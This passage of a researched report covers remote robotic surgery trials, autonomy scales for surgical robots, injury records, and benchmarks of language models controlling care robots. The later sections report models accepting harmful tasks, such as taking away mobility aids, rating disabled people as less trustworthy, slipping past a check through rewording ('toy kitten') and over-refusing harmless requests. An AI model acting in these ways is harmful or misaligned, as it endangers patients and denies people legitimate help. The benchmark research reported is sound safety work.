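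That is a good result, but 32 successes can't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If 9 per cent of remote operations failed, 32 in a row would still succeed about one time in twenty. The trial's standard was also generous, because it would have accepted a success rate up to ten percentage points below that of local surgery. The medical teams judged success themselves, using criteria set in advance, and knew where the surgeon was. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations, and dedicated lines carried the signals. Both Chinese studies used a robot made by Edge Medical and had authors from the company, so they don't independently confirm each other.

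*Remote Telesurgery Versus Local Minimally Invasive Surgery* reports a larger comparison, of 160 patients with broken pelvises. For half of them, experts in Beijing guided robotic operations in Foshan, 2,161 kilometres away. The researchers compared the two groups' records afterwards instead of assigning patients at random, so differences between the patients could have affected the results.

In India, Bhandari and colleagues completed ten remote gastric bypasses with the Indian-made SSI Mantra robot, in an average of 59 minutes each and without complications. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports five kidney and prostate operations between Kuwait and Shanghai, also without complications. The team operated between Thursday and Sunday, which avoided network congestion, but emergency surgery can't be scheduled that way. These series suggest that several robots and networks can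 work, but they are too small to reveal a problem that affects one patient in fifty.

Patel's operation of 14 June 2025 belongs with these early series. Operating from near Orlando, he removed the prostate of a 67-year-old man in Luanda, Angola's capital, in 90 minutes. Fox 35 Orlando's *Orlando surgeon performs telerobotic-assisted surgery over 7,000 miles away* reported that he planned nine more for the trial, and Hindustan Times reported that his team had done ten between the two cities by October 2026. Judging these operations requires knowing the delays, the complications and whether the cancer came back, which a count leaves out.

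On 25 October 2026, Patel removed the prostate of a 66-year-old man at AdventHealth Minneola while sitting at the group's Celebration hospital, 35 miles away. AdventHealth calls it the first reported robotic telesurgery between two US hospitals. The Food and Drug Administration had allowed the operation as research, without approving the robot for ordinary use. It was a much easier test of distance than the earlier Angolan operation, because the cable added less than a millisecond of delay. It can mainly show whether two American hospitals can organise the teams, equipment and handover. According to Mint, Patel said that questions of safety and effectiveness remain open.

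### Humanoids at the operating table

These operations all used robots built for surgery, but in July 2026 a team in San Diego reported in *Nature* that surgeons had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs by remotely controlling a Unitree G1, the same model of humanoid robot that kicked a man in the nose at a show. The G1 starts at 85,000 yuan (about $12,000), while a da Vinci has cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million, according to Global Times' *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery*.

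One senior surgeon controlled the robot in both pig operations, while an experienced assistant stood at the table to manage the camera and hold tissue aside. A second humanoid briefly held the camera during the first operation. The second pig had a minor bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled with suction and heat. Neither operation required a switch to ordinary surgery.

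Before operating with the humanoid robot, Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) tested it on a bench for *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*. Six surgeons and twelve people without medical training moved rubber rings between pegs. Their average error score was 4.5 with the humanoid, 4.6 with a research version of the da Vinci and 7.0 with hand-held instruments. The humanoid did less well at following a set path. It drew straight lines to within about 1.3 millimetres, but its circles, which should have been 80 millimetres across, were out by about 10 millimetres. A surgeon watching the tip can correct much of this error, but only after the delay.

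The humanoid can also strain the patient's abdominal wall without the surgeon easily noticing. Keyhole instruments enter through a small port in the skin and must pivot there to avoid pulling on the wall. A purpose-built robot has a mechanical pivot, but the G1 has to find the port with the camera in its head and calculate the pivot point. Small errors in that measurement grow along the length of the instrument. The surgeon is looking through a different camera, inside the body, so the assistant at the table is better placed to notice the strain.

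Liang and colleagues measured a delay of 156 ms between the surgeon's hand movement and the robot's, with no ocean in between. The cable from Florida to Angola would raise that delay to at least 236 ms. The picture would take another 80 ms to return, so the surgeon would wait at least 316 ms to see the result, plus the time to code the video. Cheap robots appeal most to hospitals that can't afford a da Vinci, but Liang's robot would respond too slowly to be safe over the longest connections. The trial on two pigs showed that the operation is possible, but it was far too small to estimate how often the operation would injure someone.

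### When the link breaks

If the connection fails, a distant surgeon can no longer monitor the patient or control the robot. Someone beside the patient has to take over until the connection is restored.

The robot can detect missing commands almost at once. If a console normally sends 1,000 commands a second, fifty will be missing after a 50 ms interruption. The instruments should then stop where they are and switch off any cutting current. Holding still is safer here than in a walking robot, which could drop the person it is carrying if it froze. The instruments should also keep their grip, since letting go might release a bleeding vessel.

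When the robot stops during an operation, time still matters for the patient. To remove a kidney tumour, a surgeon usually clamps the artery, which stops blood reaching the kidney. In Wang and colleagues' trial, this lasted a median of 16 minutes in the remote operations. A four-minute handover would use up a quarter of that time.

Tai and colleagues had three connections ready (a dedicated line, commercial broadband and 5G) and a system that could switch between them. Wang and colleagues put a second console in the patient's operating room, where a local surgeon could take control of the same robot. The surgeons talked over a separate 5G connection, so a fault in the control line would not have cut off their conversation. Wang and colleagues say that switching consoles "can be rapid" but give no time. None of their remote patients needed the switch, so the trial's perfect record is not evidence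 of how well switching works.

A small Brazilian series did test a handover. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) reports five operations between two São Paulo hospitals 5 kilometres apart. Near the end of the first, a prostate removal, a cable came loose beside the patient. The network was still working, but the remote surgeon's commands no longer reached the robot. The bedside surgeon took over and finished the last ten minutes or so, and the patient went home the next day. During another operation the power failed briefly, but a backup supply kept everything running.

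The only failure in Wang and colleagues' trial was also due to a cable, which equipment crushed before a local operation began. The patient had to wait three days. Planners should check the last few metres of cable as well as the long-distance fibre, because people wheel heavy machines over it.

Artifon and colleagues rehearsed the handover but set no numerical limit for delay, leaving the distant surgeon to decide when the picture or the response had become unacceptable. Surgeons usually decide to change methods this way, but people are bad at noticing moderate delays, and the distant surgeon may be concentrating on a difficult stitch. An alarm at a fixed delay would help, as would a rule that the bedside surgeon may take control without asking. Only one console should command the robot at a time. When the link returns, the instruments should stay still until the distant surgeon has lined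 up her handles with them, or they could jump to wherever her hands have drifted.

A standby surgeon has to be in the building. If an artery is bleeding at 200 millilitres a minute, the patient loses 100 millilitres in the 30 seconds it takes a surgeon already at the second console to get control. If the surgeon has to drive in from home and arrives after ten minutes, the patient loses two litres, about 40 per cent of an adult's blood.

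### How much skill does telesurgery save?

Patel told the Florida station WSVN (2026) that telesurgery "levels the playing field" in access to healthcare. The argument is that expert surgeons are scarce and live mostly in large cities, but they can operate on patients anywhere over a network, so telesurgery gives patients elsewhere the operations they lack.

In ordinary robotic surgery, the surgeon at the console can walk over and open the patient if something goes badly wrong. Telesurgery needs a second surgeon at the bedside to do this. Artifon and colleagues accepted a patient only if the bedside surgeon could complete the whole procedure independently. An operation of two and a half hours, about the median in Wang and colleagues' remote group, therefore takes up five hours of surgeons' time instead of two and a half. If surgeons' time is scarce, telesurgery makes the shortage worse.

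In the October operation, the surgeon beside the patient was Marcio Moschovas, lead author of *First impressions of Telesurgery robotic-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Moschovas, Rogers and colleagues, 2024), which describes an operation between Beijing and Harbin. Two specialists therefore treated one man, who lived in a region where either could have operated on him in person. That is sensible caution in a safety study, but it does not improve access to surgery. In Wang and colleagues' trial, a third of the remote patients were in Beijing while their surgeons were elsewhere. The trial tested the connection but did not test whether it brings surgeons to people who lack them.

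Supporters can reply that the person standing by needn't be as good as the expert. A competent general surgeon who can stop bleeding and finish safely, perhaps through a larger cut, might stand by for both urologists and gynaecologists. The patient would get an expert for the difficult parts, and neither would have to travel. This is a better case for telesurgery, and small hospitals could test it, but they would also need the right equipment. The bedside surgeon for one of the Brazilian operations, on a growth behind the throat, pointed out that the hospital lacked proper equipment for head and neck surgery.

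The expert also has to remain better than the local surgeon despite the delay. Nankaku and colleagues compared five senior robotic surgeons with younger surgeons who had done keyhole operations but had only brief training on robots. With a delay of 100 ms, the senior surgeons were about as fast in three of the four tasks as the younger ones were without a delay, and slower in the other. At 150 ms they were slower in all four, and took 28 per cent longer to complete a task that involved moving rings. Moving rings doesn't test judgement, which is much of an expert's value and doesn't decline with distance. But a famous surgeon on another continent may not operate better than a good one in the room.

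Hospitals would still need a local surgeon on standby even if the network were perfect, because a patient might need someone to open them up at once. In the two Chinese studies and the Brazilian series, a local surgeon had to take over one of the 55 remote operations. That figure is only a rough guide because the systems differed. Researchers would have to see about 3,000 operations in a row without a takeover to be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would need one.

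If a capable surgeon has to be there anyway, the expert could advise instead of operating. *Redefining Surgical Collaboration* describes an experienced team in Porto Alegre, Brazil, that removed a prostate while a surgeon in Luanda advised them. A delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters in a conversation, and if the connection fails, the local surgeon loses the advice but keeps control of the operation. The local surgeon also gets the practice. For most hospitals that already have a surgeon good enough to stand by, this seems a better use of an expert's time than operating remotely.

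Remote surgery makes more sense where no surgeon can stand by and the patient would otherwise get no operation. Wang and colleagues mention disaster zones, war and space missions. A ship's medic who can give an anaesthetic but can't remove an appendix might reasonably accept the risk of a broken link. Remote surgery wouldn't work on the Moon, because a radio signal from Earth takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, more than three times the delay at which surgeons failed to complete tasks on a simulator.

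## Surgical robots that carry out steps themselves

A surgeon who operates through a robot from another city still controls its every movement. Other surgical robots cut bone or remove tissue on their own while a surgeon watches. Some of these follow a fixed plan, and surgeons have used them on patients for years. A newer kind learns from demonstrations and has so far worked mainly on animal tissue.

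### Six levels of autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots because these robots lacked a scale like the one for self-driving cars. The table gives an example of each level that exists in practice.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Copies her movements, perhaps scaling them down | Controls every movement | The da Vinci |
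| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restricts her movements | Controls every movement | Yomi, an arm that keeps a dentist's drill on its planned path |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a task she has specified | Starts it, watches and steps in if necessary | A robot that stitches where she has marked |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan | TSolution One, which plans from a patient's scan and mills the bone |
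| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as she would a trainee | None that reviewers agree on |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs whole operations | Nothing | None |

The biggest change comes between levels 1 and 2. At the lower levels, the instruments stop when the surgeon's hands stop. From level 2 upwards, the robot carries on if she does nothing, unless its makers have added a control, such as a pedal, that she must keep pressing.

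Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used a version of this scale to sort robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They screened 37,981 records, mostly from 2015 to 2023, and found 49 surgical robots. They placed 42 (86 per cent) at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The level 3 robots mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

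The 86 per cent is a share of robot models. The share of operations at level 1 is probably higher, because the da Vinci, by far the most widely used surgical robot, is at that level on Lee and colleagues' scale. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, surgeons directly and continuously control every system it has cleared, a description that doesn't fit the seven robots above level 1.

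### One machine, several levels

Reviewers agree more on the scale than on where robots belong on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026) places most commercial surgical robots at level 0. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) places robots that a surgeon steers at level 1, as Lee and colleagues do. The disagreement is mostly about numbering. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot, so even a robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements starts at level 1. Under the 2017 wording, many of their 42 robots would be at level 0.

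Reviewers disagree more seriously about robots that cut bone to a plan. The surgeon approves the plan and carries out *registration*, which matches the scan to the patient's position. She then starts the robot and watches it remove the bone. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* (Jorba-Garcia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts dental robots that drill the jaw in this way at level 2, because they carry out a predefined task. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at level 3, because its software draws up the plan. Gumbs and colleagues put planned bone milling at level 4, because the machine does the cutting.

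People using the same version of the scale can still disagree about where a robot belongs. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) adopts Lee and colleagues' version but moves one robot, AquaBeam, to a different level. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the surgeon has mapped where and how deeply it should cut. Lee and colleagues place it at level 2, which suits a machine that needs the surgeon to supply the plan. Khanna and colleagues stress that it performs the procedure without the surgeon's direct control.

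| Machine | Levels assigned | What the difference turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that copies the surgeon's hands | 0 (Pescio and colleagues), 1 (Lee and colleagues, Gumbs and colleagues) | Whether level 0 can include a robot |
| Robot that cuts bone to an approved plan | 2 (Jorba-Garcia and colleagues), 3 (Lee and colleagues), 4 (Gumbs and colleagues) | Who makes the plan, or who does the cutting |
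| AquaBeam | 2 (Lee and colleagues), 3 (Khanna and colleagues) | Who makes the plan, or who carries it out |

Level 4 seems too high for bone milling, because a level 4 robot on the 2017 scale makes medical decisions, and a mill that follows an approved plan does not. But Gumbs and colleagues are right that machines already cut patients without anyone guiding the tool by hand. They also point to laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser reshapes the cornea by itself.

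An international technical report on medical electrical equipment describes a robot's autonomy by who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result, instead of by a single number (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022, *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*). With a da Vinci, the surgeon does all four. With TSolution One, the software generates a plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the cutting. Unlike a rating such as "level 3", this breakdown shows a hospital where mistakes could arise.

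Yang and colleagues write that at levels 1 to 4 the doctor is still in control "to a significant extent". Whether this is true depends on factors the scale leaves out, such as how quickly harm could happen and whether the surgeon could foresee it. A surgeon steering a level 0 robot loses all control if the connection fails. A heart pacemaker works at level 5 "in all but name", according to Gumbs and colleagues. At 60 beats a minute, it can deliver 86,400 pulses a day, and nobody could approve each one. But a cardiologist who understands the device has set its limits and can change them, so its design can still give humans adequate control.

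A robot's level of autonomy doesn't measure how dangerous it is either. Lee and colleagues place a hair transplant robot at level 3, two levels above the da Vinci, but a mistake on the scalp is much less likely to kill someone than a mistake near the aorta. They acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure.

### What robots have done by themselves

Bone suits automation because it keeps its shape and a surgeon can clamp it, whereas intestine slides, stretches and moves as the patient breathes. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which stitches two cut ends of intestine together. If the join leaks, the contents of the bowel can cause a fatal infection.

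STAR's cameras follow glowing markers on the tissue, and its software works out where the stitches should go. The surgeon chooses a plan, changes it if she likes, and starts the robot, which then times its movements to the patient's breathing and uses a force sensor to pull each stitch to the right tension. The 2017 example of robotic stitching was at level 2 because the surgeon marked the line herself. Khanna and colleagues put the newer STAR at level 3 because it proposes the plan.

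*Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, 2021) reports that STAR was more consistent and accurate than expert surgeons in tests outside the body. The team then used it on four living pigs. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that the robot placed 66.28 per cent of stitches correctly at the first attempt in live animals, with an average of 0.34 extra attempts per stitch. At that rate, a join of 20 stitches would need about seven extra attempts. The joins were still comparable to those made by surgeons using keyhole instruments, so the surgeon's chance to correct a stitch may matter as much as the robot's accuracy. Four pigs are too few to show how often the joins would leak.

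Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that learned from demonstrations (*SRT-H*, *Science Robotics*). It performed the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders not used in its training, and succeeded every time without human intervention. The organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

The system consists of two programs. The first uses camera images to choose an instruction in words, such as to clip a tube or move the left gripper closer, and the second turns that instruction into movement. The researchers trained both programs on about 18,000 demonstrations using more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, the demonstrator put the robot in a bad position on purpose, for instance by missing a grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

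Videos on the *SRT-H* project page show the robot missing the gallbladder with its gripper and overshooting with a clip. In one, it moves to clip both tubes at once instead of only one, then corrects itself. Recovering from such mistakes matters because small failure rates add up over a long operation. A robot that completes each step 99 per cent of the time would finish a 20-step operation only 82 per cent of the time.

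The robot also handled changes to its starting position and the addition of dye that looked like blood, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. Axel Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, called the result "a proof of concept". That is a fair description, since a robot that failed on 31 per cent of gallbladders would succeed on eight in a row about one time in twenty.

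Later work has been more modest. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) examines a robot that follows the thread while the surgeon stitches by hand. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* (Kuzmych, Lococo and colleagues, August 2026) still described STAR's surgery on four pigs as the most advanced example before human trials. In January 2026, Petrella and Rizzo reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* that there had been no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in humans.

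Autonomous surgical robots have, however, already treated dental patients. Jorba-Garcia and colleagues count thousands of documented implant operations with dental robots, and dozens of clinical trials. Once the dentist has defined the drill's path in and out, the most independent of these robots moves the drill into the mouth and prepares the hole by itself. So by the second half of 2026, robots were cutting patients according to a fixed plan, but the evidence for robots that learn to operate on soft tissue still came from animals.

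### Supervising a robot that is cutting

A surgeon supervising such a robot needs to be able to intervene as well as watch. In *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026) asked ten experts about a design for a robot, not yet built, that would operate in the womb. A doctor could pause, redirect or withdraw it at any time, and it would need her explicit approval before any irreversible step, such as cutting tissue. The approval rule would suit the gallbladder robot well, because a surgeon can often remove a misplaced clip but can't undo a cut through the wrong tube.

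Approving the plan protects the patient only if the robot has the patient's position right. If registration, the step that matches the plan to the patient's body, is off by three millimetres, the robot cuts the approved shape three millimetres from where it should be. The surgeon therefore needs to check the position as well as the plan, for example by touching a known point on the bone with the instrument and comparing it with the position shown on the screen. With soft tissue, she may need to check again, because the approved plan no longer fits once the tissue moves.

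Boundaries can prevent harm that happens too fast for a supervisor to stop. AquaBeam can't operate outside the limits the surgeon sets, and Yomi's arm physically restricts the dentist's drill. A boundary works even when the surgeon is tired. But it only keeps the tool inside a certain space, so it won't protect a nerve that runs through that space and doesn't appear on the scan.

Robots could also ask for help. On Lee and colleagues' scale, a level 4 robot hands control to the surgeon or asks her for information when its uncertainty exceeds a safe limit. That limit is hard to choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot would make mistakes in ten of 1,000 steps. Its alarm catches nine of them, but also goes off in 5 per cent of the other 990 steps. The surgeon then gets about 59 alarms, only nine of them real, and no warning of the tenth mistake. If she starts dismissing alarms, she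 may dismiss a real one. If the makers raise the limit to reduce false alarms, the robot will miss more mistakes. A robot can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low, for example when it mistakes one tube for another.

A surgeon must be able to intervene quickly enough to prevent harm. People can correct SRT-H by speaking to it, which is convenient for guiding a gripper. But saying "move the left gripper closer to me" takes about two seconds, and an instrument moving at five millimetres per second travels a centimetre in that time. For emergencies, the surgeon needs a pedal or button that stops the robot at once.

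A surgeon who takes over from the robot may also have to open the patient. Kuzmych and colleagues report that surgeons can quickly detach a robot that works through a single cut between the ribs and then operate by hand. With a robot that works through several cuts, they must first remove several tubes and reposition the patient. A hospital that practises only pressing the stop button therefore leaves out the steps that take longer.

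*Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for treating strokes. A robot would guide a thin tube through the arteries to a blood clot in the brain. A clinician would approve the plan for each part of the task, and the system would pause if it detected a fault. A specialist could supervise from a distance, as long as local staff knew how and when to intervene.

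### Can surgeons who rarely operate by hand still take over?

Yang, Kang and colleagues want robots to take over the hardest parts of a procedure first. In stroke treatment, local staff with modest training would insert the tube, and the robot would then steer it through the arteries. If the robot stopped halfway to the brain, the local staff would be left with a step they had never learned. The remote specialist could help only if the robot still responded to her. The patient could also lose more brain tissue during the delay, because the blood supply would still be blocked.

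This risk may still be worth taking for a patient who would otherwise wait hours for transport to a large hospital. The same paper mentions a safer option for hospitals that already have a skilled surgeon. The robot could take over simple jobs, such as sucking away blood, while the surgeon concentrates on the difficult ones. She would then keep practising the skills she would need in an emergency.

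Yang and colleagues predicted in 2017 that surgeons' dexterity and basic skills might decline as their work shifted towards diagnosis and decisions. Khanna and colleagues also worry about deskilling. Neither group gives measurements, and direct evidence about surgeons' manual skills is scarce.

The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else, such as a change in workload, may have caused the drop. Spotting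 a growth is also a different skill from stitching an artery. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

Surgeons need a lot of practice to become good. Kuzmych and colleagues report that it takes 20 to 40 robotic lung operations to reach initial proficiency. Yang, Kang and colleagues cite research on a heart valve repair in which results were still improving after 200 cases. Surgeons would probably lose such skills eventually if they stopped using them.

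Better robots also give surgeons fewer chances to practise taking over. Kuzmych and colleagues cite studies of one complex lung operation in which surgeons switched to open surgery in 6.4 per cent of robotic cases, compared with 18.2 per cent of cases with ordinary keyhole instruments. A surgeon who did 50 robotic operations a year at that rate would switch about three times. If better machines cut the rate to 1 per cent, she would switch once every two years, probably during an emergency.

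Most senior surgeons today trained by hand, so they can probably still take over from a robot. It is less clear whether the surgeons they are training now will be able to. Hospitals could require each supervising surgeon to do a minimum number of operations by hand every year, and could have them rehearse takeovers on simulators. But some patients would then have a manual operation partly to keep their surgeon in practice. If the robot were clearly better, those patients would be bearing a risk for the benefit of others, and they should know this before they agree.

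### Counting the injuries

Records of harm from surgical robots mostly concern machines that surgeons steer. The FDA keeps a public database of medical device problems, to which manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that they learn of. Hospitals have narrower duties, and reporting is voluntary for individual surgeons and patients. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 reports about robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Most of those robots are now obsolete, which limits what the figures show about current ones.

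Even a current count of reports would not give the risk of an operation. The risk depends on the number of people harmed and the number of operations, and the database doesn't reliably contain either. For example, if reports double from 100 to 200 while operations rise from 100,000 to 400,000, reports per operation halve. But if surgeons have also become half as likely to report a problem, the true risk hasn't changed. A report also doesn't prove that the robot caused the harm, since a patient can die of a heart attack during a robotic operation.

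In a newer analysis, Pagani and colleagues (2022, *Journal of Arthroplasty*) examined 263 reports to the FDA about robotic knee and hip replacements. The reports count device faults and human errors together. The most common problem in the knee reports was unexpected movement of the robot's arm, in 59 of 204. In the hip reports, it was a small registration marker left in the patient, in 19 of 59. The arm movement looks like a device fault, although a poor registration or a knock to the equipment could also cause it. Leaving a marker behind is a lapse by the surgical team, which a better-built arm would not prevent.

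Hospital and insurance records can give a rate, because they include the operations that went well. In *JAMA Surgery*, Kalata and colleagues (2023) compared robotic and ordinary keyhole gallbladder removals among more than a million patients on Medicare, the US insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. About 7 in 1,000 robotic patients had a bile duct injury that needed surgical reconstruction, compared with 2 in 1,000 of the others. The two groups may have differed in ways the records didn't capture, and some surgeons were probably still learning to use the robot. This kind of injury typically happens when a surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the smaller tube she means to cut. The robot correctly carries out the movements she makes at the controls, so a search for malfunctions would miss most of these injuries.

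With a robot like SRT-H, the same mistake would count as a device fault, because the software would be choosing the tube. Investigators would need a log of who generated, selected, executed and monitored each step to tell whether the robot had misread the picture or the surgeon had approved a bad plan. Researchers could also judge such a robot against the Medicare figures. To be reasonably confident that it injured fewer than 2 patients in 1,000, they would need to see about 1,500 operations in a row without a bile duct injury. SRT-H has so far completed its steps on eight gallbladders.

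## Public safety when care robots run on AI models and networks

*Public safety* concerns everyone who could be harmed because many robots share an AI model, an update or a security weakness. *Patient safety* is narrower, covering one robot and the person it serves. Hospitals can judge a surgical robot by counting the patients it injures. Counting injuries is a poor way to judge robots in thousands of homes that all run the same software, because a mistake in the software is in every one of them.

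### One fault in many robots

Suppose 100,000 care robots each work ten hours a day, and each has one harmful fault per million hours of work. Together they work a million hours a day, so they would injure one person a day on average, or 365 a year. Each robot would average about 274 years between harmful faults, so a family could reasonably consider its own robot safe even though the maker would have to account for all of those injuries.

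Those faults happen one at a time in different homes, but a faulty update can affect every robot at once. Suppose an update made all 100,000 robots loosen their grip at eight in the morning, when one in fifty was holding somebody up. Two thousand people would fall in the same minute, and no ambulance service could reach them all quickly.

A maker can limit the damage by updating a few robots first. If an update raises the fault rate a hundredfold, it will harm about 100 people a day across the whole fleet, but only about one a day if the maker installs it on 1,000 robots. Within three days, the maker has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful fault, and about three people will have been injured instead of 300. Updating a few robots first doesn't help with a fault that depends on the date, such as one that appears when the clocks change. It also delays security repairs that every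 robot needs immediately.

### From a request to a movement

Older care robots follow routines that programmers wrote in advance. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes a shift towards robots that plan unfamiliar tasks with a *large language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. A *vision-language model* also takes in pictures. *HomeSafe-Bench* says that safety monitoring for complex homes is still underdeveloped.

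Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, simulated a hospital robot that works roughly like this:

1. The software gives the model a description of the robot's job, a list of 11 skills, such as picking up an object, and a map of the room with its people and devices.
2. Someone makes a request, for example to bring a patient her tablets.
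3. The model replies with one skill and its details, such as going to the medication cart.
4. Conventional robot software turns that into movements of the wheels and arm.
5. The software reports that the step is complete, and the model chooses the next one.

Engineers can put a check at several points in this chain.

| Where the check is | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| On the request | An order to hit someone | A harmful act in harmless words |
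| On the plan | Tablets from another patient's drawer | A sensible plan based on a misread label |
| On each movement | Too much speed or force | The wrong tablet, delivered gently |

A safety check on a user's request depends heavily on the wording. In experiments for *HELP* (2025), a planner for household tasks refused to move a "kitten" because it could not manipulate living creatures, but began to plan when the researchers changed the word to "toy kitten". That is sensible if the object is a toy, but a confused or lying user could describe a live animal the same way.

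Some newer robots use a single model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. These robots may not produce a plan that people can read, in which case people can check only the instruction and the movement.

### An order to take away a wheelchair

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each chatbot that it was controlling a robot and asked it to rate tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. Thirty-one of the tasks were harmful, including theft, blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* published the study in 2025, with Hundt as first author.

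HuggingChat, which ran the Llama 2 model, accepted ten of the harmful tasks. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, accepted eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. The only harmful task all four accepted was moving people's mobility aids out of their reach without permission.

Moving a mobility aid is also the task a care robot is most likely to be given by someone who means no harm. Care workers often move a wheelchair or walking frame so that nobody trips over it, and an order to do so sounds like tidying. Whether it is harmful depends on whether the owner agreed and can get it back. Azeem and colleagues say the robot should act only with the owner's permission. Asking takes a few seconds, while someone whose wheelchair is out of reach may be stuck until help comes.

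The chatbots also judged some acts by their labels. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. The program that identified wolves by the snow behind them similarly gave correct answers for the wrong reason.

In a separate test of discrimination, GPT-3.5 rated blind, mute and paralysed people as less trustworthy partners for a task. It also almost always chose to ask a non-disabled person to cook dinner, whatever the other person's disability. A biased model would affect many more people than one prejudiced care worker on a ward, because the same bias would be present in every home that uses the model.

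The study is limited because no robot moved and the researchers ran each test only once. They also counted a chatbot as failing if it rated a harmful task as feasible, although a model could correctly judge that blackmail is feasible and still refuse to do it. They consider a system unsafe after one dangerous answer until someone fixes the cause, as with a critical aircraft part that fails an early test. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that the researchers want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

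### Do newer models do better?

Researchers have since tested much newer models, which refuse harmful orders more often but still make many mistakes. The percentages in the table measure different things, so they do not form a trend.

| Test | Newest models included | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azeem and colleagues | Chatbots from December 2023 | Judge 31 harmful tasks | One accepted |
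| Nakao and Takemoto | GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 | Respond to 270 harmful instructions | 6.3% of responses broke medical ethics |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | Choose, explain and plan a response to 1,632 situations | 56.1% fully right from single images, 61.5% from sequences |

Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026, and used another AI model to judge whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, 54.4 per cent of responses broke them. Newer models broke them less often, as did larger models among those whose size is public. The average was 13.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude models and 80.7 per cent for Meta's Llama models.

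The safest model still failed on about 17 of the 270 instructions, or 6.3 per cent. If 100,000 robots used that model, someone who found an instruction that worked on one robot could probably reuse it on the others.

The models were worst at refusing orders that sounded routine, such as orders to ignore an alarm or change the settings of a medical device. One order was to immediately increase the oxygen from a life-support machine. A doctor might have good reason to order that, but a visitor would not, so the robot also needs a way to identify who is speaking and check what they have authority to order.

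A hospital that can't send patients' information to an outside company may need an *open-weight* model, which it can download and run itself. The median failure rate was 72.8 per cent for the open-weight models and 23.7 per cent for the proprietary ones. Keeping a robot's language software offline, as Respess and colleagues recommend, could therefore protect a resident's privacy but make the robot less reliable.

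Extra medical training didn't solve this: only seven of the 14 models that had it did better than the general models they came from. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly reduced the average failure rate of the 17 worst models from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent, but it also made one small medical model refuse 96.3 per cent of harmless requests, up from 7 per cent.

These results come from a simulation in which GPT models wrote most of the instructions and judged the answers. The researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could, so some models might do better in normal use.

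*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models in November 2026. Each model was shown images of a situation and had to decide whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions. When the images formed a sequence, it could also recover from a mistake or call a human. An answer counted as fully right only if the model chose the correct response, identified any risk and proposed a workable next step.

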